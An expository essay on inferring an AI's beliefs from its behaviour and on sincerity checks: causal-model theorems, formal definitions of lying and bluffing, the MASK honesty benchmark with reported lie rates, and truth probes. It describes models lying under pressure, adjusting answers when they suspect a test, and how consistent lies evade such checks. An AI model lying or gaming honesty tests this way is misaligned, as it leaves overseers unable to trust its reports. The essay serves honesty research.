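The theorem applies to almost all environments that meet these conditions. The exceptions depend on exact coincidences, such as a variable that affects how much an outcome varies but never its average.

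If the agent's regret is zero, its choices determine the exact causal model of everything that influences its utility. If the regret is small, they determine an approximate model whose error grows in proportion to the regret, and some weak causal links may be undetectable.

The proof relies on finding the point at which the agent changes its decision. Suppose the controller gains 1 if it opens the pipe while the valve is closed, loses 1 if it opens the pipe while the valve is open, and gets 0 if it does nothing. The plant's power supply may affect the valve. An engineer hides the light from the controller and proceeds as follows:

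1. She considers two interventions. One switches the power on and leaves the valve alone, so that the valve is closed with an unknown probability r. The other forces the valve open.
2. She lets a random device choose the first intervention with probability q and the second with probability 1 − q, and she tells the controller the value of q.
3. She varies q and finds where the controller starts to open the pipe.

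The expected utility of opening the pipe is

q(2r − 1) − (1 − q) = 2rq − 1,

so an ideal controller opens it when q exceeds 1/(2r). If it starts at q = 0.625, then r is 0.8. The engineer repeats the procedure with the power switched off and finds that the controller starts at about 0.833, so r is now 0.6. The difference shows that the power affects the valve.

She can also find out how often the power is on, although the controller's utility depends only on the valve and the pipe. If she leaves the power alone in the first intervention and the controller starts at about 0.667, the valve is closed 75% of the time overall. If s is the probability that the power is on, then 0.8s + 0.6(1 − s) = 0.75, so s = 0.75. Richens and Everitt work backward in the same way from variables that affect utility directly to those that affect it indirectly.

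For a perfect agent, the recovered model is the true model of the environment, so the theorem leaves little room for false beliefs. Suppose the controller believes that r is 0.9 when it is really 0.8. It then starts opening the pipe at q = 0.556, where the true expected utility of opening it is −0.11. If the engineer requires a regret below 0.11, this controller fails the test. She can still infer its false belief from the switching point, but she can no longer rely on its model being accurate, so she has to assume that it maximizes expected utility according to that model.

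Levine points out that the theorem does not show how the agent represents the model internally, or whether it does. An observer can recover the model from the agent's choices, but those choices could in principle come from an enormous table of responses. His example of a machine that would fail the test is a thermostat, which succeeds only while its surroundings stay as its designer expected. If someone connects it to an air conditioner instead of a heater, it triggers more cooling whenever the room gets colder.

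The proof also allows the observer unlimited exact queries. Levine lists as an open problem how many experiments the observer would need if she saw only one sampled action each time. He also describes a later theorem by Richens, Everitt and Abel for agents that pursue sequences of goals and whose actions do affect their environment. If an agent succeeds across a large enough family of such goals, its policy must reveal the environment's transition probabilities. For sequences of n goals, the error shrinks in proportion to 1/√n.

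### Predicting behavior in a new environment

An observer has usually seen an agent in only one or a few environments. In *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025) ask how well she can predict its decisions in a new one. They assume that the agent maximizes expected utility according to its own causal model, that she can observe the utility it receives, and that the agent is grounded, meaning that it correctly predicts the effects of each of its decisions in the environment where she observed it.

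Their main example is a medical AI that chooses between two treatments. In the training environment, the outcomes are:

| Patients | Share | Recover with treatment 0 | Recover with treatment 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good blood pressure | 40% | One half | All |
| Poor blood pressure | 60% | One third | One third |

A hospital now wants to use the AI for patients who also take a drug that gives everyone good blood pressure. Everyone with good blood pressure recovered with Treatment 1, which makes it look like the best choice. But those patients had good blood pressure without the drug, and they may differ in other ways from patients who need it.

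Bellot and colleagues describe two causal models that both fit the training data exactly. In one, 80% of patients on the drug recover with treatment 1 and 20% with treatment 0. In the other, 40% recover with treatment 1 and 80% with treatment 0. An AI would choose treatment 1 if it had the first model and treatment 0 if it had the second, but we can't tell from its past behavior which one it has.

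The data do limit how strongly the AI can prefer either treatment. The drug changes nothing for the 40% of patients who would have had good blood pressure anyway. Within this group, treatment 1 cures everyone and treatment 0 cures half, which gives treatment 1 a lead of 0.4 − 0.2 = 0.2 as a share of all patients. The AI could believe anything about the other 60%. At one extreme, it believes that treatment 0 would cure all of them and treatment 1 none, and at the other extreme the reverse. The expected advantage of treatment 1, as the AI sees it, is therefore between

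0.2 − 0.6 = −0.4 and 0.2 + 0.6 = 0.8.

Since this range includes both negative and positive numbers, the observer cannot rule out either decision. If 90% of patients had good blood pressure without the drug, and treatment 1 had the same lead of 0.2, the range would be 0.1 to 0.3, and she could be sure that the AI would choose treatment 1. Prediction is generally easier when the new situation was common in training.

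Bellot and colleagues prove that these limits are the best possible under their assumptions. They also calculate how the limits widen under weaker ones:

| What the observer assumes about the medical AI | Advantage of treatment 1, as the AI sees it |
|---|---|
| It is grounded and values measured recovery | −0.4 to 0.8 |
| Its probabilities may be wrong by up to 0.1 (in total variation distance) | −0.55 to 0.88 |
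| It values its own idea of recovery, which applies to at least 90% of measured recoveries | −0.64 to 0.82 |
| Its idea of recovery may be unrelated to the measured one | −1 to 1 |

The range is also −1 to 1 if the AI knows only that something about blood pressure will change, but not what, so past behavior gives no help. More environments can narrow the range. If the AI were also grounded in an environment where the drug had set everyone's blood pressure, the observer would know exactly how it compared the treatments there. Richens and Everitt can recover a complete model because they assume good performance under a whole family of such interventions.

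Observers cannot infer some of an AI's beliefs from its behavior, even in the original environment. Suppose 70% of the patients in one demographic group recover with a treatment. Bellot and colleagues prove that a grounded AI's behavior is compatible with it believing that any share of those patients, from none to all, would have recovered had they belonged to another group. An observer therefore cannot tell from behavior whether the AI considers its decisions fair by this comparison.

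### Where knowledge of the goals comes from

Each of these results starts from something that the observer must already know or assume:

| Result | What the observer needs in advance | What behavior adds |
|---|---|---|
| Brafman and Tennenholtz | Utilities, the decision rule, the possible situations and the effects of actions | Which situations the agent treats as plausible |
| Savage | That the axioms apply, and that an outcome's value does not depend on the state | Probabilities and utilities |
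| Richens and Everitt | Utilities, the relevant variables, and good performance under many interventions | A causal model |
| Bellot and colleagues | Utilities or a related measure, the agent's accuracy in training, and what will change | Limits on its preferences in a new environment |

The reward that developers used to train an AI system is the obvious candidate for its utility function. But Levine warns that an agent often does not adopt this reward as its own goal, especially when its environment differs from the one where it trained. The training reward is evidence about the agent's goals, just as a designer's prior is evidence about a network's prior.

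An observer could instead ask the system what it wants or believes. Its answer is also behavior, and interpreting it requires another assumption about the system's goals. McCarthy would count a machine's assertions among its beliefs unless we also ascribe to it a goal that involves lying. If a controller reports that the valve is closed and then opens the pipe, it may believe its report and want to avoid a spill. Or it may believe that the valve is open, want a spill, and have said "closed" so that nobody would stop it.

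## What a sincerity check can establish

A sincerity check compares what a system asserts with what it believes, so the result depends on how the checker ascribes beliefs to the system. For example, a controller that reports that a valve is closed and then opens the pipe is lying only if it believes the valve is open.

### Sincere assertions, lies and bluffs

*A Formal Account of Dishonesty* (Sakama, Caminada and Herzig, 2014) defines the main terms in a logic of belief, intention and communication. In this section, Cσ means "the speaker communicates σ to the hearer" and Bσ means "the speaker believes σ".

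- **Sincere communication:** Cσ ∧ Bσ.
- **Lie:** Cσ ∧ B¬σ, and the speaker intends the hearer to believe σ.
- **Bullshit:** Cσ ∧ ¬Bσ ∧ ¬B¬σ, so the speaker has no belief either way.

The last term comes from the philosopher Harry Frankfurt. For example, a financial consultant who charges by the hour might tell a client to buy stocks without having any opinion on whether that is wise. Sakama and colleagues prove that when a speaker communicates a statement and intends the hearer to believe it, exactly one of the three descriptions applies.

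The definitions don't depend on whether σ is true. A sincere speaker can therefore be mistaken, and a speaker who says what she believes to be false has lied even if it turns out to be true. The definitions also cover only what a speaker says. Sakama and colleagues treat withholding information separately, as keeping quiet about something one believes so that the hearer won't believe it. A check on assertions would miss a monitor that withheld information in this way.

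*The Ditmarsch Tale of Wonders* (van Ditmarsch, 2011) uses the same three conditions on belief to classify announcements as truthful, lying or bluffing, but leaves out intention. That suits a simple monitor, which has no obvious intentions. "Bluff" is also a handier word for a statement made without a belief either way.

Deception also involves the hearer. *Experiments with Detecting and Mitigating AI Deception* (Sahbane, Ward and Åslund, 2023) uses a definition from earlier work by Ward and colleagues. One agent deceives another about φ if it intentionally causes the other's decision, the other falsely believes φ, and the deceiver does not believe φ. An agent believes φ if it acts as though it had observed that φ is true, and would have acted differently if it had observed that φ is false. Roughly, an agent intends an outcome if it would be content with a different policy once that outcome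 was guaranteed.

The example is a game in which a signaller is strong with probability 0.9 and weak otherwise. The signaller defends or retreats, and an opponent who sees this choice decides whether to attack. The signaller gets 2 points for avoiding an attack, and 1 point for defending if it is strong or retreating if it is weak. The opponent wants to attack only a weak signaller, so it attacks if the signaller retreats and holds back if the signaller defends. A weak signaller therefore gets 2 points for defending and 1 for retreating, so it defends. The opponent then falsely believes that the signaller is strong, and the signaller has deceived it.

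The signaller's own belief is harder to classify. The signaller observes that it is weak, but it would defend whether it was weak or strong, so by the behavioral definition it has no belief about its strength. If we read its defense as a claim to be strong, the claim is then a bluff. By the definition based on local states, the signaller knows that it is weak, and the same claim is a lie.

Sahbane and colleagues can test a policy for deception by going through every possible setting of the game. They used this test during training to stop an agent from learning deceptive policies, and it worked in both of their small games. But the game's definition includes what could happen, how probable it is and what each agent wants. Someone checking a real system usually has to supply at least some of this information.

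### The verdict on the valve report

Suppose the valve monitor prints "The valve is closed" whenever its light is green. The valve is closed in w1 and open in w2 (sensor stuck) and w3 (lamp miswired). If we leave intention aside, as van Ditmarsch does, the verdict on the message depends on the normality set:

| Normality set | What the monitor believes | Verdict on its message |
|---|---|---|
| {w1} | The valve is closed | Sincere |
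| {w2, w3} | The valve is open | Lie |
| {w1, w2} | Neither | Bluff |

Rewording the message as "I believe that the valve is closed" doesn't help. Sakama and colleagues prove that agents cannot bluff about their own beliefs, because an agent that lacks a belief also believes that it lacks that belief. The reworded message is therefore a lie under the normality set {w1, w2}, although the original was only a bluff.

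Under every normality set that contains at least one of the three situations, "The light is green" is sincere and "The light is red" is a lie. In general, if a statement doesn't mention belief, the machine's knowing whether it is true settles the verdict. If the machine doesn't know, each of the three verdicts follows from some normality set.

The plant could move the valve report into the settled group by adding a switch that the valve presses when it is shut. If the monitor prints its message only when the switch is down, and no run in the system combines a pressed switch with an open valve, then the monitor knows that the valve is closed, and its message is sincere whichever normality set we choose. But this verdict still assumes that we have the right set of runs. If the switch can jam in the down position while the valve is open, all three verdicts are possible again.

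A checker can sometimes find insincerity without a prior. If the monitor prints "closed" and "open" in the same local state, no normality set makes both messages sincere, so at least one is a lie or a bluff, but the check doesn't show which.

A threshold for belief also makes long reports harder to check, because an agent can believe each statement in a report without believing all of them together. A monitor might sincerely report in separate messages that each of three valves is closed, while the single message "All three valves are closed" would be a bluff. This can't happen in the logic of Sakama and colleagues, where an agent that sincerely communicates two statements also sincerely communicates their conjunction. A checker who uses thresholds must therefore decide whether to grade a report sentence by sentence or as a whole.

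### Four kinds of certificate

Designers of communication languages for software agents ran into this problem in the 1990s, when some of these languages required an agent to assert only what it believed. *A new semantics for the FIPA agent communication language* objects that one such standard relies on beliefs and intentions that generally can't be determined from outside the agent. An engineer who still wants to certify that a system is sincere has at least four options.

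She can certify only statements that the machine knows to be true. This fits Caminada's definition of a lie in *Truth, Lies and BS* as saying what one *knows* to be false. In Sergot's protocol, a sender that has received an acknowledgment would get a certificate for "The bit arrived". The original valve monitor would get none for its message, which is the only one that matters to the plant. Careful modeling also makes certificates rarer, because each fault added to the model can only reduce what the machine knows. Caminada's definition also misses some liars. If a machine wrongly believes the valve is open and says "closed" to mislead the operator, its statement is true, so it cannot know the statement to be false.

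Another option is to declare a class of priors and issue a certificate only if the verdict holds for all of them. Suppose the light is green. Let r₂ be the probability of w2 divided by that of w1, and r₃ the probability of w3 divided by that of w1. The monitor's credence that the valve is closed is

1 / (1 + r₂ + r₃).

If the engineer declares that r₂ is between 0.01 and 0.05 and r₃ is between 0.01 and 0.03, the lowest credence is 1/1.08 ≈ 0.926 and the highest is 1/1.02 ≈ 0.980. With a threshold of 0.9, the message is sincere under every prior in the class. If a colleague thinks r₂ could be as high as 0.10, the lowest credence falls to 1/1.13 ≈ 0.885, and the message is a bluff under some priors in the wider class.

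The engineer can avoid arguing over the class by publishing the boundaries instead:

| r₂ + r₃ | Verdict on "The valve is closed" |
|---|---|
| Below 1/9 | Sincere |
| From 1/9 to 9 | Bluff |
| Above 9 | Lie |

Anyone with a view about the faults can then look up the verdict. But the class of priors is hard to justify. Maintenance records could support a range for r₂ as a fact about the plant's sensors, but they don't show that the monitor's own prior is within that range. If the engineer cautiously declares every prior that gives all three situations some probability, the credence can be anything strictly between 0 and 1, and she can certify nothing beyond what the monitor knows.

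A third kind of certificate states the prior as an assumption: "This message is sincere, assuming that the sensor and lamp work." If belief is defined as knowledge relative to an assumption α, the engineer only has to verify that the monitor knows that α implies its message, which a computer can check. A reader who doubts that the lamp works learns little from the certificate. A supplier could also make the message sincere in every case by choosing "the valve is closed" as α.

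A regulator could limit this by making the supplier declare α in advance and keep it for every message. With "the sensor and lamp work" as the fixed assumption, a monitor that printed "open" next to a green light would be lying. The monitor could also include the assumption in its message by printing "If the sensor and lamp work, the valve is closed." This is true in all three situations, so the monitor can say it sincerely under any normality set. The operator then has to judge for herself whether the sensor and lamp work.

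The remaining option is to build the system with beliefs that one can look up. The engineer gives the monitor an explicit belief store, lets it print only sentences that the store implies, and verifies that the program obeys this rule. With a related aim, Wooldridge's *Verifying That Agents Implement a Communication Language* defines a language for which it is realistic to verify that an agent means what the language requires, and shows that a simple example system complies.

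This is the most conclusive of the four, because the engineer checks the machine's own data. But she has to design the machine around the store, since a file of notes added to a trained language model might not guide what the model does.

One could also define messages without reference to belief. *A new semantics for the FIPA agent communication language* notes that some languages define them by the commitments a speaker takes on, which observers can fully verify. An agent that says "The valve is closed" might, for example, commit itself to correcting the statement if it receives contrary evidence. Operators may find that commitment more useful than sincerity, but an insincere agent could keep it too.

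### Answers under pressure

Researchers who test language models for honesty usually try to measure the models' beliefs by asking them questions. MASK, the best-known test of this kind, is designed to separate honesty from accuracy (Ren, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025, *The MASK Benchmark*). A model that says something false because it doesn't know better is inaccurate, but a model is dishonest only if it contradicts its own belief.

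Each of the 1,500 examples concerns a proposition with a known answer, such as whether the US poverty rate in 2020 was above 5%. The test has four steps:

1. Give the model a prompt that creates a reason to lie, such as a request for a press statement that the truth would spoil.
2. Ask about the same proposition three times in neutral terms. For yes-or-no propositions, ask two related questions as well.
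3. Have a second language model extract the position taken in each reply. If the neutral answers are inconsistent, record "no belief".
4. Count a lie if the statement under pressure differs from the belief.

Ren and colleagues wrote the prompts so that someone could plausibly use the reply to mislead people, but the test does not check for an intention to deceive.

In 2025, well-known models lied on between 26.6% (Claude 3.7 Sonnet) and 63.0% (Grok 2) of examples, with GPT-4o at 44.5%. No model in this group openly stated its belief in more than 46% of cases. Across 27 models, those trained with more computation tended to be more accurate (a rank correlation of 0.87) but less honest (−0.60).

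Honesty scores, the percentage of examples on which a model does *not* lie, have risen a great deal since then. Scale Labs' *MASK*, a public ranking that uses 500 unpublished examples, listed two models at about 96% and GPT-4o at 60% in October 2026. *Honesty & Hallucinations*, a summary of an Anthropic report from April 2026, gives 95.4% for Claude Mythos Preview and 90.3% for Claude Opus 4.6. But progress is not steady. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1, published in September, describes that model as less honest under pressure than other recent Claude models. It more often follows instructions to assert claims it knows to be false when it judges them fairly harmless.

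These scores depend on what the graders count as a lie. A model that has no consistent belief but makes a definite statement under pressure is bluffing by van Ditmarsch's definition, but MASK counts both this and evasive replies as not lying. Scale Labs acknowledges that unclear beliefs raise the honesty score, and puts evasions and missing beliefs together at about 25% to 35% of responses. For example, a model with an honesty score of 60% and a 30% share of such responses would have lied on 40% of the examples and stated its belief on only 30%.

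A model that answered yes-or-no questions at random would get an honesty score of about 97%. The chance of three matching answers to the neutral question is 1/4, and the chance that both related answers fit is also 1/4, so the test would find a belief in 1 case in 16. The statement under pressure would contradict that belief half the time, so the model would count as lying in 1 case in 32. This probably doesn't explain the high scores of recent models, since Ren and colleagues found that larger models pass the consistency checks more often. But the score still needs to be reported with the number of cases where the test finds no belief. In an online discussion of *The MASK Benchmark*, a reader argued for changing the score for this reason, and the researchers pointed to an appendix with a version that excludes those cases.

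Role-play matters even more. SpaceXAI's *Grok 4.6 Model Card* reports dishonesty rates of 0.67% for Grok 4.5 and 1.90% for Grok 4.6 on a modified test that does not count a reply as a lie when the model is obviously playing a role. This exclusion has some basis in the formal definitions, because an actor's lines are not meant to convince anyone. But many MASK prompts work by giving the model a role, and an operator who reads a false press statement may not know that the model was acting. The new figures are not comparable with older ones such as the 63.0% for Grok 2.

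The choice can have practical consequences, because companies have used MASK to decide whether a model is safe to release. According to the post *xAI's new safety framework is dreadful*, xAI set a limit of 50% dishonesty and a week later announced a coding model with a dishonesty rate of 71.9%.

### Using answers to check answers

Ren and colleagues define a model's belief as the answer it gives without pressure to lie, provided that it answers related questions consistently. Like the normality set for the valve monitor, this definition gives us a rule for ascribing a belief based on facts about the machine. It assumes that pressure to lie doesn't change what the model believes, and that the answer given without it is sincere.

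The first assumption needs justification, since a different prompt puts the model in a different local state. Ren and colleagues protect it by excluding prompts that contain new evidence. For 27% of the examples in the unpublished set, the facts appear in the prompt, and the testers assume the model believes them without asking about its beliefs.

The second assumption is circular if the purpose is to find out whether a model is sincere, because the test relies on some of the model's answers to judge the others. Suppose a language model reports on the valve and in fact believes that it is open:

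| Neutral answer | Answer under pressure | Result of the test | Correct verdict on the answer under pressure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open | Open | Honest | Sincere |
| Open | Closed | Lie | Lie |
| Closed | Closed | Honest | Lie |
| Closed | Open | Lie | Sincere |

The test is accurate only when the neutral answer is sincere. It counts a model as honest if the model tells the same lie in both settings. A model that suspects a test may also adjust its neutral answers to look good, which makes them a weaker baseline.

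Ren and colleagues checked their method in two ways. First, they labeled 150 examples by hand, and their labels matched the automatic ones in 86.4% of cases. This tests whether the second model reads the replies correctly, not whether the replies express beliefs. Second, after GPT-4o had answered under pressure, they asked it whether its answer had been true. Its admissions and denials matched the test's results in 83.6% of cases. This makes it less likely that the test merely detects confusion, but trusting an admission still requires assuming that the model's reply expresses what it believes.

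The assumption is reasonable for ordinary facts. Highly capable models answer more than 70% of the neutral questions correctly, which would be hard to explain if they were hiding what they knew. The assumption is much less safe for questions that a model might have a standing reason to answer falsely, such as whether it broke a rule during its last task, because the pressure to lie is then present even when the question is neutral.

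### Truth probes

Researchers can also look for beliefs inside the model. A truth probe is a small separate program that estimates whether a language model takes a sentence to be true. It receives some of the model's activations while the model processes the sentence, but not the sentence itself. Researchers often train the probe on sentences with known truth values and then apply it to new ones.

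In *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, Herrmann and Levinstein (2024) describe an early probe that was more than 80% accurate on a data set that contained sentences such as "Paris is the capital of France" but no negations. When they added sentences such as "Paris is not the capital of France", its accuracy on common facts dropped to between 40% and 60%, even if they also trained it on some negated sentences. The probe had therefore not found what the model believed.

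They propose four standards for calling an internal representation a belief. A representation can meet each of them to a greater or lesser degree.

| Standard | What it requires | Why it is not enough alone |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | The readings are mostly true where the model should know the answer | Other properties, such as being easy to verify online, can match truth on the same sentences |
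| Coherence | The readings obey logic and stay the same when someone rewords a sentence | Many patterns that are not beliefs are coherent too |
| Uniformity | One method of decoding works for all subjects | A representation could be uniform and still stand for something other than truth |
| Use | The model relies on the representation to produce its output | Its effect on the output depends on the model's goals |

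Coherence has the same weakness as normality sets. Herrmann and Levinstein point out that "true in situation w" is perfectly coherent for any situation w. A probe that decoded this property would give the readings of an agent whose normality set contained only w. The laws of belief don't rule out such an agent, so a probe trained only to find coherent readings may detect the wrong pattern.

The accuracy standard rules out some candidates by assuming that the model believes the truth about easy questions. Philosophers call this the principle of charity, and use it to explain how we begin to understand a speaker of an unknown language. It avoids the circularity of judging answers by other answers, but only by making a different assumption. It also helps least where a sincerity check matters most, in telling honest mistakes from lies. A probe that has learned to detect truth rather than belief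 would flag every honest mistake as a lie, because its reading would contradict what the model sincerely says. Herrmann and Levinstein therefore treat accuracy on settled questions as a starting point for finding false beliefs later.

Use is the standard that connects a reading with the model's behavior. Researchers can test it by editing the activations. Suppose a model advises someone to take an umbrella rather than a newspaper into the rain. If researchers push its representation of "Umbrellas help keep people dry" toward falsity and the model then recommends the newspaper, this is evidence that the model relied on that representation. Experiments have shown such effects on direct questions about truth, but Herrmann and Levinstein say that no comprehensive tests exist for other tasks. Truthful and deceptive models both need accurate beliefs, so researchers must know something about a model's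 goals to predict how the edit should change its output.

The evidence on uniformity was discouraging when Herrmann and Levinstein wrote. Another group had found that the direction in activation space separating true from false sentences seemed to differ between positive and negative statements about cities. Better decoding methods could produce more encouraging evidence. Herrmann and Levinstein think that if no representation meets the four standards reasonably well, it would not be very useful to say that language models have beliefs.

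Even an excellent probe would produce many false alarms if lies were rare. Suppose a model lies in 10 of 1,000 reports, and a probe misreads its belief 5% of the time. On average, the probe would flag 9.5 of the lies and 49.5 of the 990 sincere reports. Only about 16% of the flagged reports would be lies, so a flag would be a reason to investigate a report but wouldn't establish that the model lied.

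### When several measures agree

Each of these measures relies on an assumption that it can't confirm by itself. Using neutral answers assumes that the model is sincere when nothing is at stake, using probes assumes that it believes the truth about easy questions, and using actions assumes that we know what it wants. A defender of sincerity checks can reply that because these assumptions differ, the three measures are unlikely to agree on the same wrong belief by accident.

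Suppose a model reports that the valve is closed, and an engineer thinks it equally likely that the model believes the valve is open and that it does not. She has three measures. Each indicates "open" 80% of the time if the model believes that the valve is open, and 30% of the time if it does not. When one measure indicates "open", the odds of that belief become 8 to 3, or 73%. When three independent measures do, the odds are

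(8/3)³ ≈ 19 to 1,

which is about 95%. The even odds that she started with are a prior too, but it is her prior about the machine, and more evidence about the machine can correct it.

If the three measures always err together, the second and third add nothing and she should stay at 73%. So the reply depends on how independent the measures are. A model's neutral answer and its later admission of lying are both outputs that a deceptive model could falsify. A probe trained on the model's own answers would reproduce their errors. A probe is a better second source if it was trained on sentences with known truth values and its readings also predict what happens when researchers edit the activations.

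Ren and colleagues made one such comparison. They used models' choices between outcomes to estimate how much each model values honest actions over dishonest ones. Models that valued honesty more lied less often on MASK. The correlation was −0.52 when the researchers included examples without a consistent belief, and stronger when they excluded them. This supports the view that MASK measures a tendency to lie. However, the stated choices are themselves answers, and the comparison is between models, so it can't settle whether any particular statement was a lie.

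Measures of a model's belief that look independent could also agree because they all reflect claims that are common in its training text. A model might answer "closed" because people usually write that a green light means a closed valve, and a probe might detect the same association. An engineer can separate belief from familiarity by telling the model, in a private note, that this plant wired its lights backward, so green means open. If the model's neutral answer and a well-tested probe then both switch to "open", and the model also stops opening the pipe when the light is green, familiar text can't explain the combination. If the model still tells the operator that the valve is closed, there is a strong case that it is lying.

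She could not build such a case against the original monitor. It has no activations to probe, no other answers to compare and no actions besides its message, so every measurement would show only the same green light.
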